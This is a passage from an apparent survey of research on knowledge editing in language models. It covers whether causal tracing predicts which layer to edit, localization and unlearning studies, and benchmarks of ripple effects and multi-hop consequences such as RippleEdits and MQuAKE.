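Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME's edits in the middle layers as a sign that tracing finds where facts are stored. But they compared a tracing map averaged over many statements with edit scores averaged over many facts at each layer. These averages can match even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore made the comparison one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

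Hase and colleagues had reason to doubt that finding where a fact is stored shows where to edit it. In GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, counting from 1 (layers 3 to 8 in the MEMIT paper, which counts from 0). When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts individually, the effects for many peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME at layer 6 almost always changed the model's answer.

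### One fact at a time

The 652 facts came from a tenth of the CounterFact dataset. The researchers kept only the prompts that GPT-J completed correctly, about a third of that sample, because a fact the model doesn't know has no location to find. They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28).

Meng and colleagues' rewrite score was a percentage over many edits, and comparing facts requires a score for each one. The 2023 study therefore divides the rise in the new answer's probability by the largest rise possible:

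rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raises the new answer from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90.

The tracing effect is also a fraction. Adding noise to the subject lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the effect is the share of that loss recovered when the experimenter restores the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" 92.3% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time after the noise is added. If restoring some layers raised this to 46.2%, the effect would be one half. For each layer, the researchers used the largest effect they found at any token.

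Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there, whereas they should have been easier if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the differences between facts in editing success. It also disappeared (−0.006) when the researchers used Meng and colleagues' original, unscaled measures, so the minus sign doesn't deserve much weight. At most layers the correlation was close to zero.

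### What the percentages mean

Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and asked what best predicts an edit's rewrite score. Alone, the layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect at that layer explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

Variance measures how spread out the scores are. If you guessed the overall average score for every edit, your squared errors would add up to some total. Guessing the average for each edit's layer instead would shrink that total by 94.7%, while guessing from the tracing effect alone would shrink it by 1.6%. Using the tracing effect as well as the layer would take off a further tenth of a percentage point. On the scale from 0 to 1, guesses from the layer were typically off by about 0.07, and guesses from the tracing effect by about 0.32.

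The 94.7% is mostly due to the last layer, layer 28. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, so most of the spread must come from edits to that one. No attention block follows it to carry ROME's change from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt.

Nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeds, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict, so the correlation could be near zero even if tracing works. This somewhat weakens the headline numbers as evidence against tracing. It matters much less for the study's other measures, on which edits varied a good deal. For scores on rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in ROME's results. Tracing alone explained 0.1%, and adding it to the layer brought the total to 30.3%.

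Tracing might also fail to predict edit success because facts are spread so thinly over the layers that every layer holds part of each one, and so every edit lands partly in the right place. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis on only the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The choice of layer alone explained 92.7% of the variation in edit success, and layer and tracing effect together explained 92.9%. The researchers got the same result with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset of factual questions called ZSRE, and with another method of locating facts, which sets a block's outputs to zero and measures how much the probability of the right answer falls.

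### Four tasks designed to rescue the link

Replacing a fact with a false one might be the wrong test of whether causal tracing shows where to edit. Tracing measures how much a state helps the model give the true answer on a noisy prompt, whereas ROME edits the model to give a false answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that resemble tracing to different degrees and tested them with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

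The example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and the model completes it with "Spain". The original task, called error injection, is to raise the probability of "Sweden". For each task, the table shows the method with which tracing was most useful. The last two columns give percentages of the variance in rewrite scores.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Method | Explained by layer | Added by tracing |
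|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise "Sweden" | Fine-tuning, 1 or 5 layers | 75.6 or 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Raise the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | ROME | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Lower "Spain" | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | 64.3 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Raise "Spain" further | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Raise "Spain" on the noisy prompt | Fine-tuning, 5 layers | 63.4 | 3.2 |

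The erasure row is perhaps the most surprising, because tracing was almost useless for choosing where to delete a fact. Even someone who accepts that a new fact can go anywhere might expect that deleting an old one requires finding it.

Only fact forcing showed a clear positive relationship, and even there tracing added about three points. Fact forcing has no practical use. It was designed to match tracing as closely as possible, with the same noisy input and the same goal of recovering the true answer, so that the researchers could compare it with the other tasks and find which feature mattered. The choice of target answer made little difference, and neither did raising a probability instead of lowering it, so they attributed the relationship to the noise. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

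### How an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit at layer 6 can succeed even when the tracing effect for that fact peaks at layer 18. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers at others. In their words, "Many layers *could* store a fact, and it happens that some *do*." Information about the subject builds up over many layers, and a large enough change at one could outweigh the contributions of five or ten others, whether earlier or later.

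ROME could plausibly change a fact by editing a layer that never stored it. Its gradient search optimizes a new value vector for the model's final answer, so the vector outweighs what the other layers add, including layers that still hold the old fact.

The hypothesis goes further than Meng and colleagues' conjecture, which covered only the middle MLP blocks. The 2023 study also points out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages its performance, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it is odd that a fact can enter at almost any depth. The researchers left this puzzle to later work.

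They also argue that tracing and editing involve different questions, namely where information about a fact is present while the model processes a prompt, and where an intervention best changes the output. A correct answer to one may not help with the other. On this view, tracing has been useful for drawing attention to the last token of the subject and to MLP blocks, where edits do work better on average, but it doesn't show which layer to edit for a given fact.

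The study used two models, the larger of which had 6 billion parameters, and short English prompts about a fixed set of relations. It tested particular methods of locating and editing facts, all at the level of whole layers. Its authors acknowledge these limits and caution against applying their conclusions more widely.

### Can a successful edit show where something is stored?

The 2023 study tested whether locations predict successful edits. Researchers often reason in the other direction. When editing a component changes the model's behaviour as intended, they conclude that the component was responsible for that behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on a case where the evidence looked excellent.

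Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Heads are smaller attention units that work in parallel. An earlier method had trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then picked the 16 heads where the classifier did best and pushed their activations in the "true" direction, which made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random heads, the effect was much weaker and often not visible at all. Taken alone, these results seem to be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 chosen heads.

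But the comparison depends on how good the edits are. The classifier and the push both came from the same activations, so heads with a poor classifier would also get a badly aimed push. The researchers therefore looked for the best edit at a given set of heads by training the model to prefer truthful answers to false ones while changing only what those heads contributed. At the 16 chosen heads, the best edit did about as well as training all the attention blocks without this restriction, and so did the best edits at many of the random sets.

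An edit to 16 heads might work only because it can change so many, so they also tried editing 24 single heads, chosen at random. At five of these, the edit was as effective as the unrestricted training. The classifier had not done well on any of the five.

They conclude that a successful local edit is, by itself, little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. The experiment targets truthfulness across hundreds of questions, which is much broader than a single fact such as the city of the Space Needle, and it involves attention heads instead of MLP blocks. Location still mattered, since 19 of the 24 single heads did *not* match the unrestricted training. The heads that the classifier picked also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which may mean they matter for something other than what the model writes. Even so, the result removes one support for the 2022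 argument. ROME's success at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL shows that a fact can be changed there, but further evidence is needed to show that it was stored there.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, give another argument against the idea of a storage site. The thesis in the title comes from Dai and colleagues (2022), who claimed that a fact can be traced to two to five hidden units in the MLP blocks, which they called knowledge neurons. They scored each unit by how strongly the answer's probability responds as the unit's activation rises from zero to its normal value.

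Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, they found one unit associated with "this" and "that" and another with "these" and "those". Switching off the plural unit made plural words such as "two" and "several" less likely, along with "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but doesn't have to. The unit seems to encode which words tend to occur together, a broader pattern than the grammatical rule. But switching off the units reversed the model's choice between the grammatical and ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases.

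A method that appears to locate facts locates grammar just as readily and at the same depth in the model, and the units it finds do not determine the model's answer in either case. The researchers also found that causal tracing does not consistently show MLP blocks recalling a fact early and attention copying it late. This two-stage pattern is absent for grammatical prompts and for many factual ones. In their view, MLP blocks store patterns of word use that fall short of knowledge.

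They agree with the 2023 study about tracing but reject its broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change its behaviour. They think the understanding was too narrow because it was limited to the MLP blocks, and that researchers should study the whole circuit that leads to an answer, including attention.

### Cases where better localization helped

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did something close to this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, the most direct reply to the 2023 study. They distinguish two ways of locating a fact. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only the effect on the final answer. The other way is to work out the steps of recall and find the components that carry out each step. In their account, some MLP layers look up a fact about the subject and add it to the subject's vector, and later components extract the fact and turn it into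 an answer.

They worked with three models from 2024 (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B) and 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and noted where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned the models to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, updating only the components each method selected and keeping the number of trainable weights the same across methods.

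Their results agree with the earlier negative finding as far as tracing is concerned. Editing the components that tracing selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. Editing the lookup layers was better, and the difference showed up in tests that go beyond the original wording:

- When the question became multiple choice, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited anywhere else.
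- The researchers retrained edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits guided by tracing, as much as 63% of the supposedly overwritten information came back. After edits to the lookup layers, about 20% did.
- Classifiers applied to the early layers could still read off the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing. They found the least trace of it after edits to the lookup layers.

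The last finding is what we would expect under the override hypothesis, in which an edit can outweigh the old fact in the output but leave it in place earlier in the model. The hypothesis also explains how both studies can be right. The rewrite score measures whether the model gives the new answer, and editing almost any layer can achieve that. But the location of the edit seems to matter for removing the old fact.

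These findings have some limits. Most localizations did about equally well when the task was, for example, to change the sport of *every* basketball player to golf. The retraining test gave useful results on only one of the tasks, because relearning was too easy or too hard on the others. Finding the lookup layers required manual analysis, with a different procedure for general facts than for sports.

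In all of these studies, nobody knows where the language model really keeps a fact, so researchers can check a localization method only against another localization method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They took two existing models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights.

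They then used existing methods to try to make the models forget three of the groups, which covered details such as email addresses and phone numbers. To test whether the methods changed the right weights, they measured how often a weight that stored the information showed a stronger sign of editing than one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best method scored 0.515. That method still made the model stop giving out the email addresses, and its effect on answers was close to the ideal. AlphaEdit, the editing method that uses earlier tracing results to choose its layers, caused the least forgetting.

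For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues gave a very simple method the true list of weights. Its score of 0.915 was expected, since it had the answer. It was also the best or nearly the best at forgetting while keeping the other groups' details. After further training on other data, it leaked the fewest email addresses under repeated questioning, but the best ordinary method did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers.

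This is good evidence that knowing the location helps if there is one. But the researchers created these locations by restricting the training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models have them. They acknowledge that memories in normally trained models may not be very localized. The locations are also very different from the layer that tracing is meant to find, because each group's weights are scattered at random through most of the network.

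How well a model separates pieces of information may matter as much as where it stores them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Removing the targeted knowledge did less damage to the rest in models with more disentangled representations, where different pieces of information share less structure. This was true for all three algorithms tested.

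### Choosing a layer in 2026

For ordinary edits, recent work suggests that choosing a separate layer for each fact gains little. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer and recorded which layer worked best. Because this chooses the layer with hindsight, it gives an upper limit on what any method for locating facts could achieve. They compared it with using the single layer that was best on average for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, with a variant of ROME, the single layer scored 98.7% in GPT-2 XL, 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B and 100% in Gemma3-12B, while the best layer for each fact scored 100% in all three models.

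The gap was larger on WikiBio, another of the five datasets they used. In Gemma3-12B, editing each fact at its own best layer gave 93.0%, editing every fact at the best single layer gave 85.4%, and editing at the layer chosen by causal tracing gave 68.2%. The best single layer differs between models, but the researchers could identify it from a separate set of facts. They also propose estimating it from gradients, without trial edits, and report that this works better than causal tracing.

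The layer that tracing finds for a fact may not be well defined. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring these methods, tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only one example, but if it is typical, it offers a further reason for the weak correlations found in 2023, because a location that changes with the wording can't predict much about an edit that is supposed to hold for every wording.

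Tracing is a better guide to which layers are best to edit on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ranked layers by tracing and by edit success, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.98 for LLaDA but only 0.33 for Dream, in which editing worked well over a much broader range of layers than tracing picked out. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested an editor on Gemma3 models that handle both images and text. Layers chosen by tracing beat a fixed choice of the last three layers on four of five measures, mostly by less than half a point. Choosing layers separately for each input gave the best rewrite results but did slightly worse than tracing on two of the other measures.

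Many researchers therefore still use tracing to pick a range of layers. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select a run of neighbouring layers to edit in each of six models. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to knowledge of rules. In GPT-J, the effects for a rule's formula and its description in words peak in layers 2 to 4, and those for particular instances of the rule peak in layers 13 to 15, so the method edits the two groups of layers separately. Neither practice conflicts with the 2023 result, which concerned the layer for an individual fact. It is still unclear whether the gains that Guo and colleagues found at the lookup layers extend to other kinds of facts, and whether anyone can find the equivalent of LACUNA's known weights in a model that was trained without them.

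## When a fact is edited, do its consequences change too?

An edited model can score well on rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood tests and still contradict itself. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it might still recommend hotels in Paris to people who want to see the tower.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced the term ripple effect in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They define an edit's severity as the number of fact triples that a model must add, change or delete to fit the new fact. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit, because it changes the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. Giving the singer Prince another sibling is a mild one.

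### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues explain their six criteria with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the singer Prince. The criteria cover only facts within two steps of the edited one.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because being a sibling works in both directions |
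| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
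| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

Preservation and relation specificity concern facts that should stay the same, and the other four criteria concern facts that should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls the changes that should happen "positive ripple effects" and damage to facts that should stay the same "negative ripple effects."

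The benchmark built on these criteria, RippleEdits, contains three kinds of edit. Recent edits are real facts that were added to or changed in Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, after July 2022. Random and popular edits are false because they replace the true object with another of the same type, such as making London the capital of France. The subjects of popular edits have heavily read Wikipedia pages.

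The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' paper gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the statistics table lists 4,000: 2,000 recent, 1,000 random and 1,000 popular. The paper also describes drawing 200 random facts from each of ten groups, which would make 2,000 random edits and account for the difference.

For 54 relations, they wrote by hand the wording of the questions and the rules for what follows from an edit, which gave about 19 to 27 questions per edit. They counted an edit only if the model gave the new answer afterwards, and a question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. On GPT-J, this left about a third of the questions about recent and random edits and 76% of those about popular ones. Failed edits and gaps in the models' knowledge therefore can't explain the results.

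### What RippleEdits found

Cohen and colleagues applied MEND, ROME and MEMIT to models released between 2019 and 2023, the largest being GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. The edited models scored between 38 and 66 out of 100, averaged over the six criteria.

Even these averages overstate performance on most of the criteria. After MEMIT edits to popular facts in GPT-2 XL, the average was 49.6, but two thirds of that came from scores of 100 on both subject aliasing and preservation. The model scored 6.7 on logical generalization, 45.2 and 21.2 on the two kinds of composition, and 24.3 on relation specificity.

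Scores on aliases were at least 86.8 in every setting. Scores on the other criteria were generally lower and varied widely between models, methods and kinds of edit. On logical generalization, for example, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 for random facts and 5.5 for popular ones. The researchers suggest that popular subjects are harder because more depends on them. In Wikidata, the subject of a popular edit has 115 facts on average, compared with 13 for a random edit. If they are right, edits work worst for the best-known facts, which a model has stored most reliably. ROME's average score rose steadily with model size, from a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX.

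In-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged, gave the best results. It puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been Prince's sibling" before the question. On average it beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. For popular facts in LLaMA, logical generalization was 57.2 with in-context editing and 22.0 with ROME.

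With in-context editing, GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) averaged between 77.7 and 90.3, depending on the kind of edit, but its logical generalization score was only 31.0 for popular facts and 33.3 for recent ones. So the models could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. But the word "imagine" in the prompt makes this a somewhat different test, because a person can say what would follow if Prince had another brother without believing that he has one.

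### How the models failed

An edited model can miss a consequence in several ways, which have different implications for whether facts are separate. If stored facts were completely separate, we would expect the model to keep giving its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures by hand for each of six combinations of model and method. They labeled a failure "no effect" if the model gave its original answer, "abstaining" if it produced something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and "noise" if it gave a wrong name or irrelevant text.

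For ROME, failures in which the edit had no effect on the related fact made up 27% of all failures on GPT-2, 24% on GPT-NeoX and 20.5% on LLaMA. The rest of its failures on LLaMA were abstentions (45%) and noise (34.5%). In-context editing produced more abstentions, which made up 71% of its failures on LLaMA. In every combination of method and model, at least 68% of the failures were abstentions or noise, and the researchers conclude that editing usually introduces erroneous changes instead of leaving related facts alone.

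Some of the 68% follows from how the categories are defined. For questions about preservation and relation specificity, the original answer is the right one, so a failure can't count as "no effect". The published breakdown isn't split by criterion, so it doesn't show how large that part is. Still, many of the edits seem to have disturbed answers about related facts without replacing them with the right ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) likewise found that correct answers turned wrong up to five steps away from an updated fact.

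### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the other main benchmark from that year. Each of its questions depends on a chain of two to four facts. For example, to say who is married to the British prime minister, a model needs to know who the prime minister is and whom that person married. If an edit changes the prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer should change too.

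Many of the edits are much stranger than that. One case changes the creator of the film WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model then has to name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, California, where Stanton's employer, Pixar, is based, to Beijing, because Watt's employer is the University of Glasgow.

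The benchmark has 9,218 cases with false edits, and most experiments used 3,000 of them. Another 1,868 cases use real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. Each case has three versions of its question, and the model got credit for answering any one correctly.

The table shows GPT-J's results on the false edits, in percent. For the last column, the prompt included worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

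| Method | Recalls every single fact in the chain | Answers the chained question | Answers it after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model had every fact it needed but answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly, so it would be unfair to expect 100% after editing. If ROME's new facts worked as well as the old ones, we might expect a score of about 34%, which is 84.6% of 40.5%. The actual score was 7.4%. The 40.5% may slightly overstate the model's reasoning ability, because some of the original answers could have appeared in GPT-J's training text, whereas no text connects WALL-E to Beijing, but the gap is large even allowing for this.

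Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods were "hard coding" new answers into the weights instead of integrating the new facts. Written reasoning raised accuracy after ROME edits to 19.9%, still only half that of the unedited model.

Results on the real changes were similar. After editing with ROME and MEMIT, GPT-J recalled almost all the new facts but answered 0.3% of the chained questions correctly, down from 34.3% before the edits. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it reached 11.3% after ROME edits. MEND did much better here, at 38.2% with written reasoning, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. The researchers suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing certain relations, such as who a country's head of state is.

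They also tried a method, MeLLo, that leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a list outside the model. The model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each in turn. After each answer, it checks the most relevant entry on the list and corrects the answer if the two conflict. On the false edits, GPT-J with MeLLo scored 38.9% when the list held the edits for one case and 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000 cases. GPT-3.5 scored 52.1% and 30.9%. MeLLo gets many of the consequences right, but it leaves the old facts in the weights.

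The original set of 3,000 cases contained a mistake that affects the larger of these tests. An edit for one case could change the answer to another, and *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that this made 998 of the official answers wrong when a model received the edits for all the cases together. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The mistake doesn't affect the table above, because they edited the model for one case at a time.

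### Newer models and methods

GPT-J is from 2021, so these results might reflect old models and old editing methods. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. On MQuAKE's false edits, all four combinations scored between 6.8% and 7.4%, about the same as GPT-J in 2023. On edits that reflect real changes, Llama scored 45.3% with MEMIT and 43.6% with AlphaEdit, while Qwen scored 22.0% and 22.7%. AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect old facts, did no better than MEMIT at getting the consequences of new ones right.

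The researchers' own method, EchoEdit, scored 68.6% on the false edits and 89.4% on the real ones with Llama. It collects facts that the edit might affect into a graph, prompts a language model to update them, and uses the graph to answer the question step by step. The model's weights stay the same, and a separate procedure works out the consequences.

RippleEdits scores depend heavily on how researchers apply the benchmark. For popular facts, Shi and colleagues report 8.2% for AlphaEdit on Llama and 11.2% on Qwen. In *SUIT* (2025), which used 100 popular edits, AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical generalization, 48.2% and 0% on the two kinds of composition, 100% on both aliasing and preservation, and 59.7% on relation specificity. The plain average of these scores is about 55%. *EchoEdit* uses a weighted average over criteria and does not mention the 2023 filters, so comparing its totals with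 earlier ones would be misleading. Scores for single criteria are more informative. In *SUIT*, none of the three methods tested scored above 26% on logical generalization or above zero on the second kind of composition, the one in the Paisley Park question.

*EngramEdit* (2026) describes a more promising approach, which updates facts in a memory component that the model reads from as it runs. It reports that this improves accuracy on MQuAKE, including on chains of four facts, because each written reasoning step can retrieve the updated entry for the next fact.

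*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) generates its tests automatically. Software finds regularities in a database of facts, and a language model writes questions from them. Each answer is scored out of 100 by its word overlap with the expected answer. After ROME edits to the medium-sized GPT-2, scores fell from 16.4 on the edited facts to 8.7 on the facts that should follow. With constrained fine-tuning of a larger GPT-2, they fell from 24.6 to 0.45.

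This is weak evidence, though. The tests covered only GPT-2 models, and a score below 25 on the edited facts suggests that many of the edits hadn't worked. A method that edits individual hidden units showed the opposite pattern, scoring 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the related ones. It seems implausible that a model would learn a fact's consequences so much better than the fact itself.

### Real updates on models from 2025

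Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, tested more recent models, including Qwen-3, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025. The study used correct, up-to-date facts that the models lacked. Some questions came from a September 2025 version of Wikidata, and others concerned programming and mathematics.

For each question, they first asked the model ten times about each fact it would need, and counted a fact as unknown if the most common answer was wrong. They then supplied the missing facts, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning, and asked the full question. A model passed only if its final answer was right and its reasoning contained all the required facts. The table gives pass rates in percent on the Wikidata questions.

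| Model | No new facts | New facts in the prompt | New facts by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-3 (1.7 billion) | 4.5 | 83.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion) | 10.3 | 77.7 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | not tested |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference, but the prompt made a very large one for every model except Llama. In-context editing also had the advantage in 2023, and in the Qwen models that advantage is much larger. Fine-tuning is less targeted than ROME or AlphaEdit, so the right-hand column doesn't show how those methods would have done.

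The advantage of putting new facts in the prompt is limited. When Feng and colleagues included the missing facts for 500 questions at once, the smaller Qwen-3 model's pass rate fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. On programming questions, new facts in the prompt barely helped any model. Even o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, included all the required facts in 77.0% of cases but passed in only 40.6%.

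They also found that a model can reach the right answer using wrong facts. With the new facts in the prompt, Llama gave the right final answer to 34.0% of the Wikidata questions but used all the right facts in only 13.2%. For instance, a model might use the former president instead of the new one and still name the right birthplace for the president's spouse, because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. MQuAKE partly guards against this by excluding edits that leave the final answer unchanged.

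### What should follow from a false edit?

All these tests depend on knowing the right answer after an edit. Hase and colleagues argue in their 2024 critique of model editing that often nobody knows it. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country, so it isn't obvious what probability a model should now give to Obama being American.

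The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that in such cases we should consider the possible world most similar to our own. This helps with some examples, but here it isn't clear which world is most similar. A world in which Trudeau is American changes one man's nationality, and so does one in which Obama is Canadian. The second arguably requires more changes, because only citizens can be president of the United States, but the first gives Canada a prime minister from another country. The same problem is common, because learning that a familiar fact is false usually leaves several possibilities open.

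Nobody could list all the consequences of a more extreme edit, such as one that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese. Hase and colleagues point out that this is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a model's beliefs. To be confident that an editing method works, we would want to test it on the model's most deeply held beliefs, but for those edits we have no standard for judging success.

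The right consequences of an edit also depend on what else the model believes, as a puzzle about ravens illustrates. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems, absurdly, to be evidence that all ravens are black. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects are left to check. If every raven you have seen was black and there is only one object in the world you haven't seen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If there are billions of unseen objects, the apple is almost no evidence at all. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and we would have to know an edited model's background beliefs to say whether it drew the wrong one.

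Many consequences are also only probable. If biologists discover a new animal and tell us it is a vertebrate, this should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Experts may reasonably disagree, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

The Prince edit has a problem of this kind. Cohen and colleagues list the singer's mother among the facts that should stay the same, but elsewhere in the paper they give a rule that siblings have the same mother. Under that rule, Prince's mother would have to become Carminowe's, unless Carminowe got Prince's mother instead or the two were half-brothers. They checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them sound, but they were checking that each question made sense and had the right type of object for the relation, not whether the expected answer had to follow.

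Moteu Ngoli and colleagues change the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian in a language model, and expect her husband's nationality to change too because spouses usually have the same citizenship. But a person who learned that Hobson was Australian might reasonably conclude only that she had married a foreigner.

If an edit leaves it open who Prince's mother is, "unknown" is a sensible answer, but RippleEdits counts it as a failure. Abstentions were 45% of ROME's sampled failures on LLaMA and 71% of those for in-context editing, so some of these failures may be reasonable answers. Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-3 abstained on 49% of a sample of logical generalization questions and LLaMA on only 28%, which may be why GPT-3, the larger model, scored lower on them.

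But the objection doesn't explain the most striking results. A chained question needs only the new fact and some other facts that the edit gives no particular reason to change. The benchmark changes the edited facts and holds the rest fixed, as people ordinarily do when asked to suppose that one thing were different. So if James Watt had created WALL-E, he would still have worked for the University of Glasgow, though someone could insist that he would probably have worked for Pixar. The objection has even less force for real changes. When Rishi Sunak became prime minister, there was a fact about whom the prime minister was married to, yet GPT-J answered only 0.3% of such questions correctly after being edited with ROME.

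### A small world with known answers

Hase and colleagues responded to their own objection by building an artificial world in which they could calculate what should follow from an edit. They took names and relations from Wikidata and generated a corpus of simple subject-relation-object sentences, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". They also chose five pairs in which one kind of fact depends on another. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship.

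The corpus had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 true facts. It was deliberately noisy, so different sentences might give the same person different occupations. Some sentences contained "and", "or" and "not", or labelled another sentence true or false. A small transformer with 83 million parameters, trained on this corpus, memorised more than 90% of the facts.

To work out the right answers, they used a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to claims and updates them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. This one mostly counts sentences. For a given subject and relation, the probability of an object *o* is

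P(*o*) = (1 + nₒ) / (K + N),

where nₒ is the number of sentences that give *o* as the object, N is the number of sentences for that subject and relation, and K is the number of possible objects. The 1 in the numerator means that an object nobody has mentioned yet still has a small chance. For facts that depend on others, the model averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) × P(university), summed over universities.

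An edit counts as new evidence, usually equivalent to 1,000 sentences. (In another version, it counts as just enough sentences to make the new fact at least 95% probable.)

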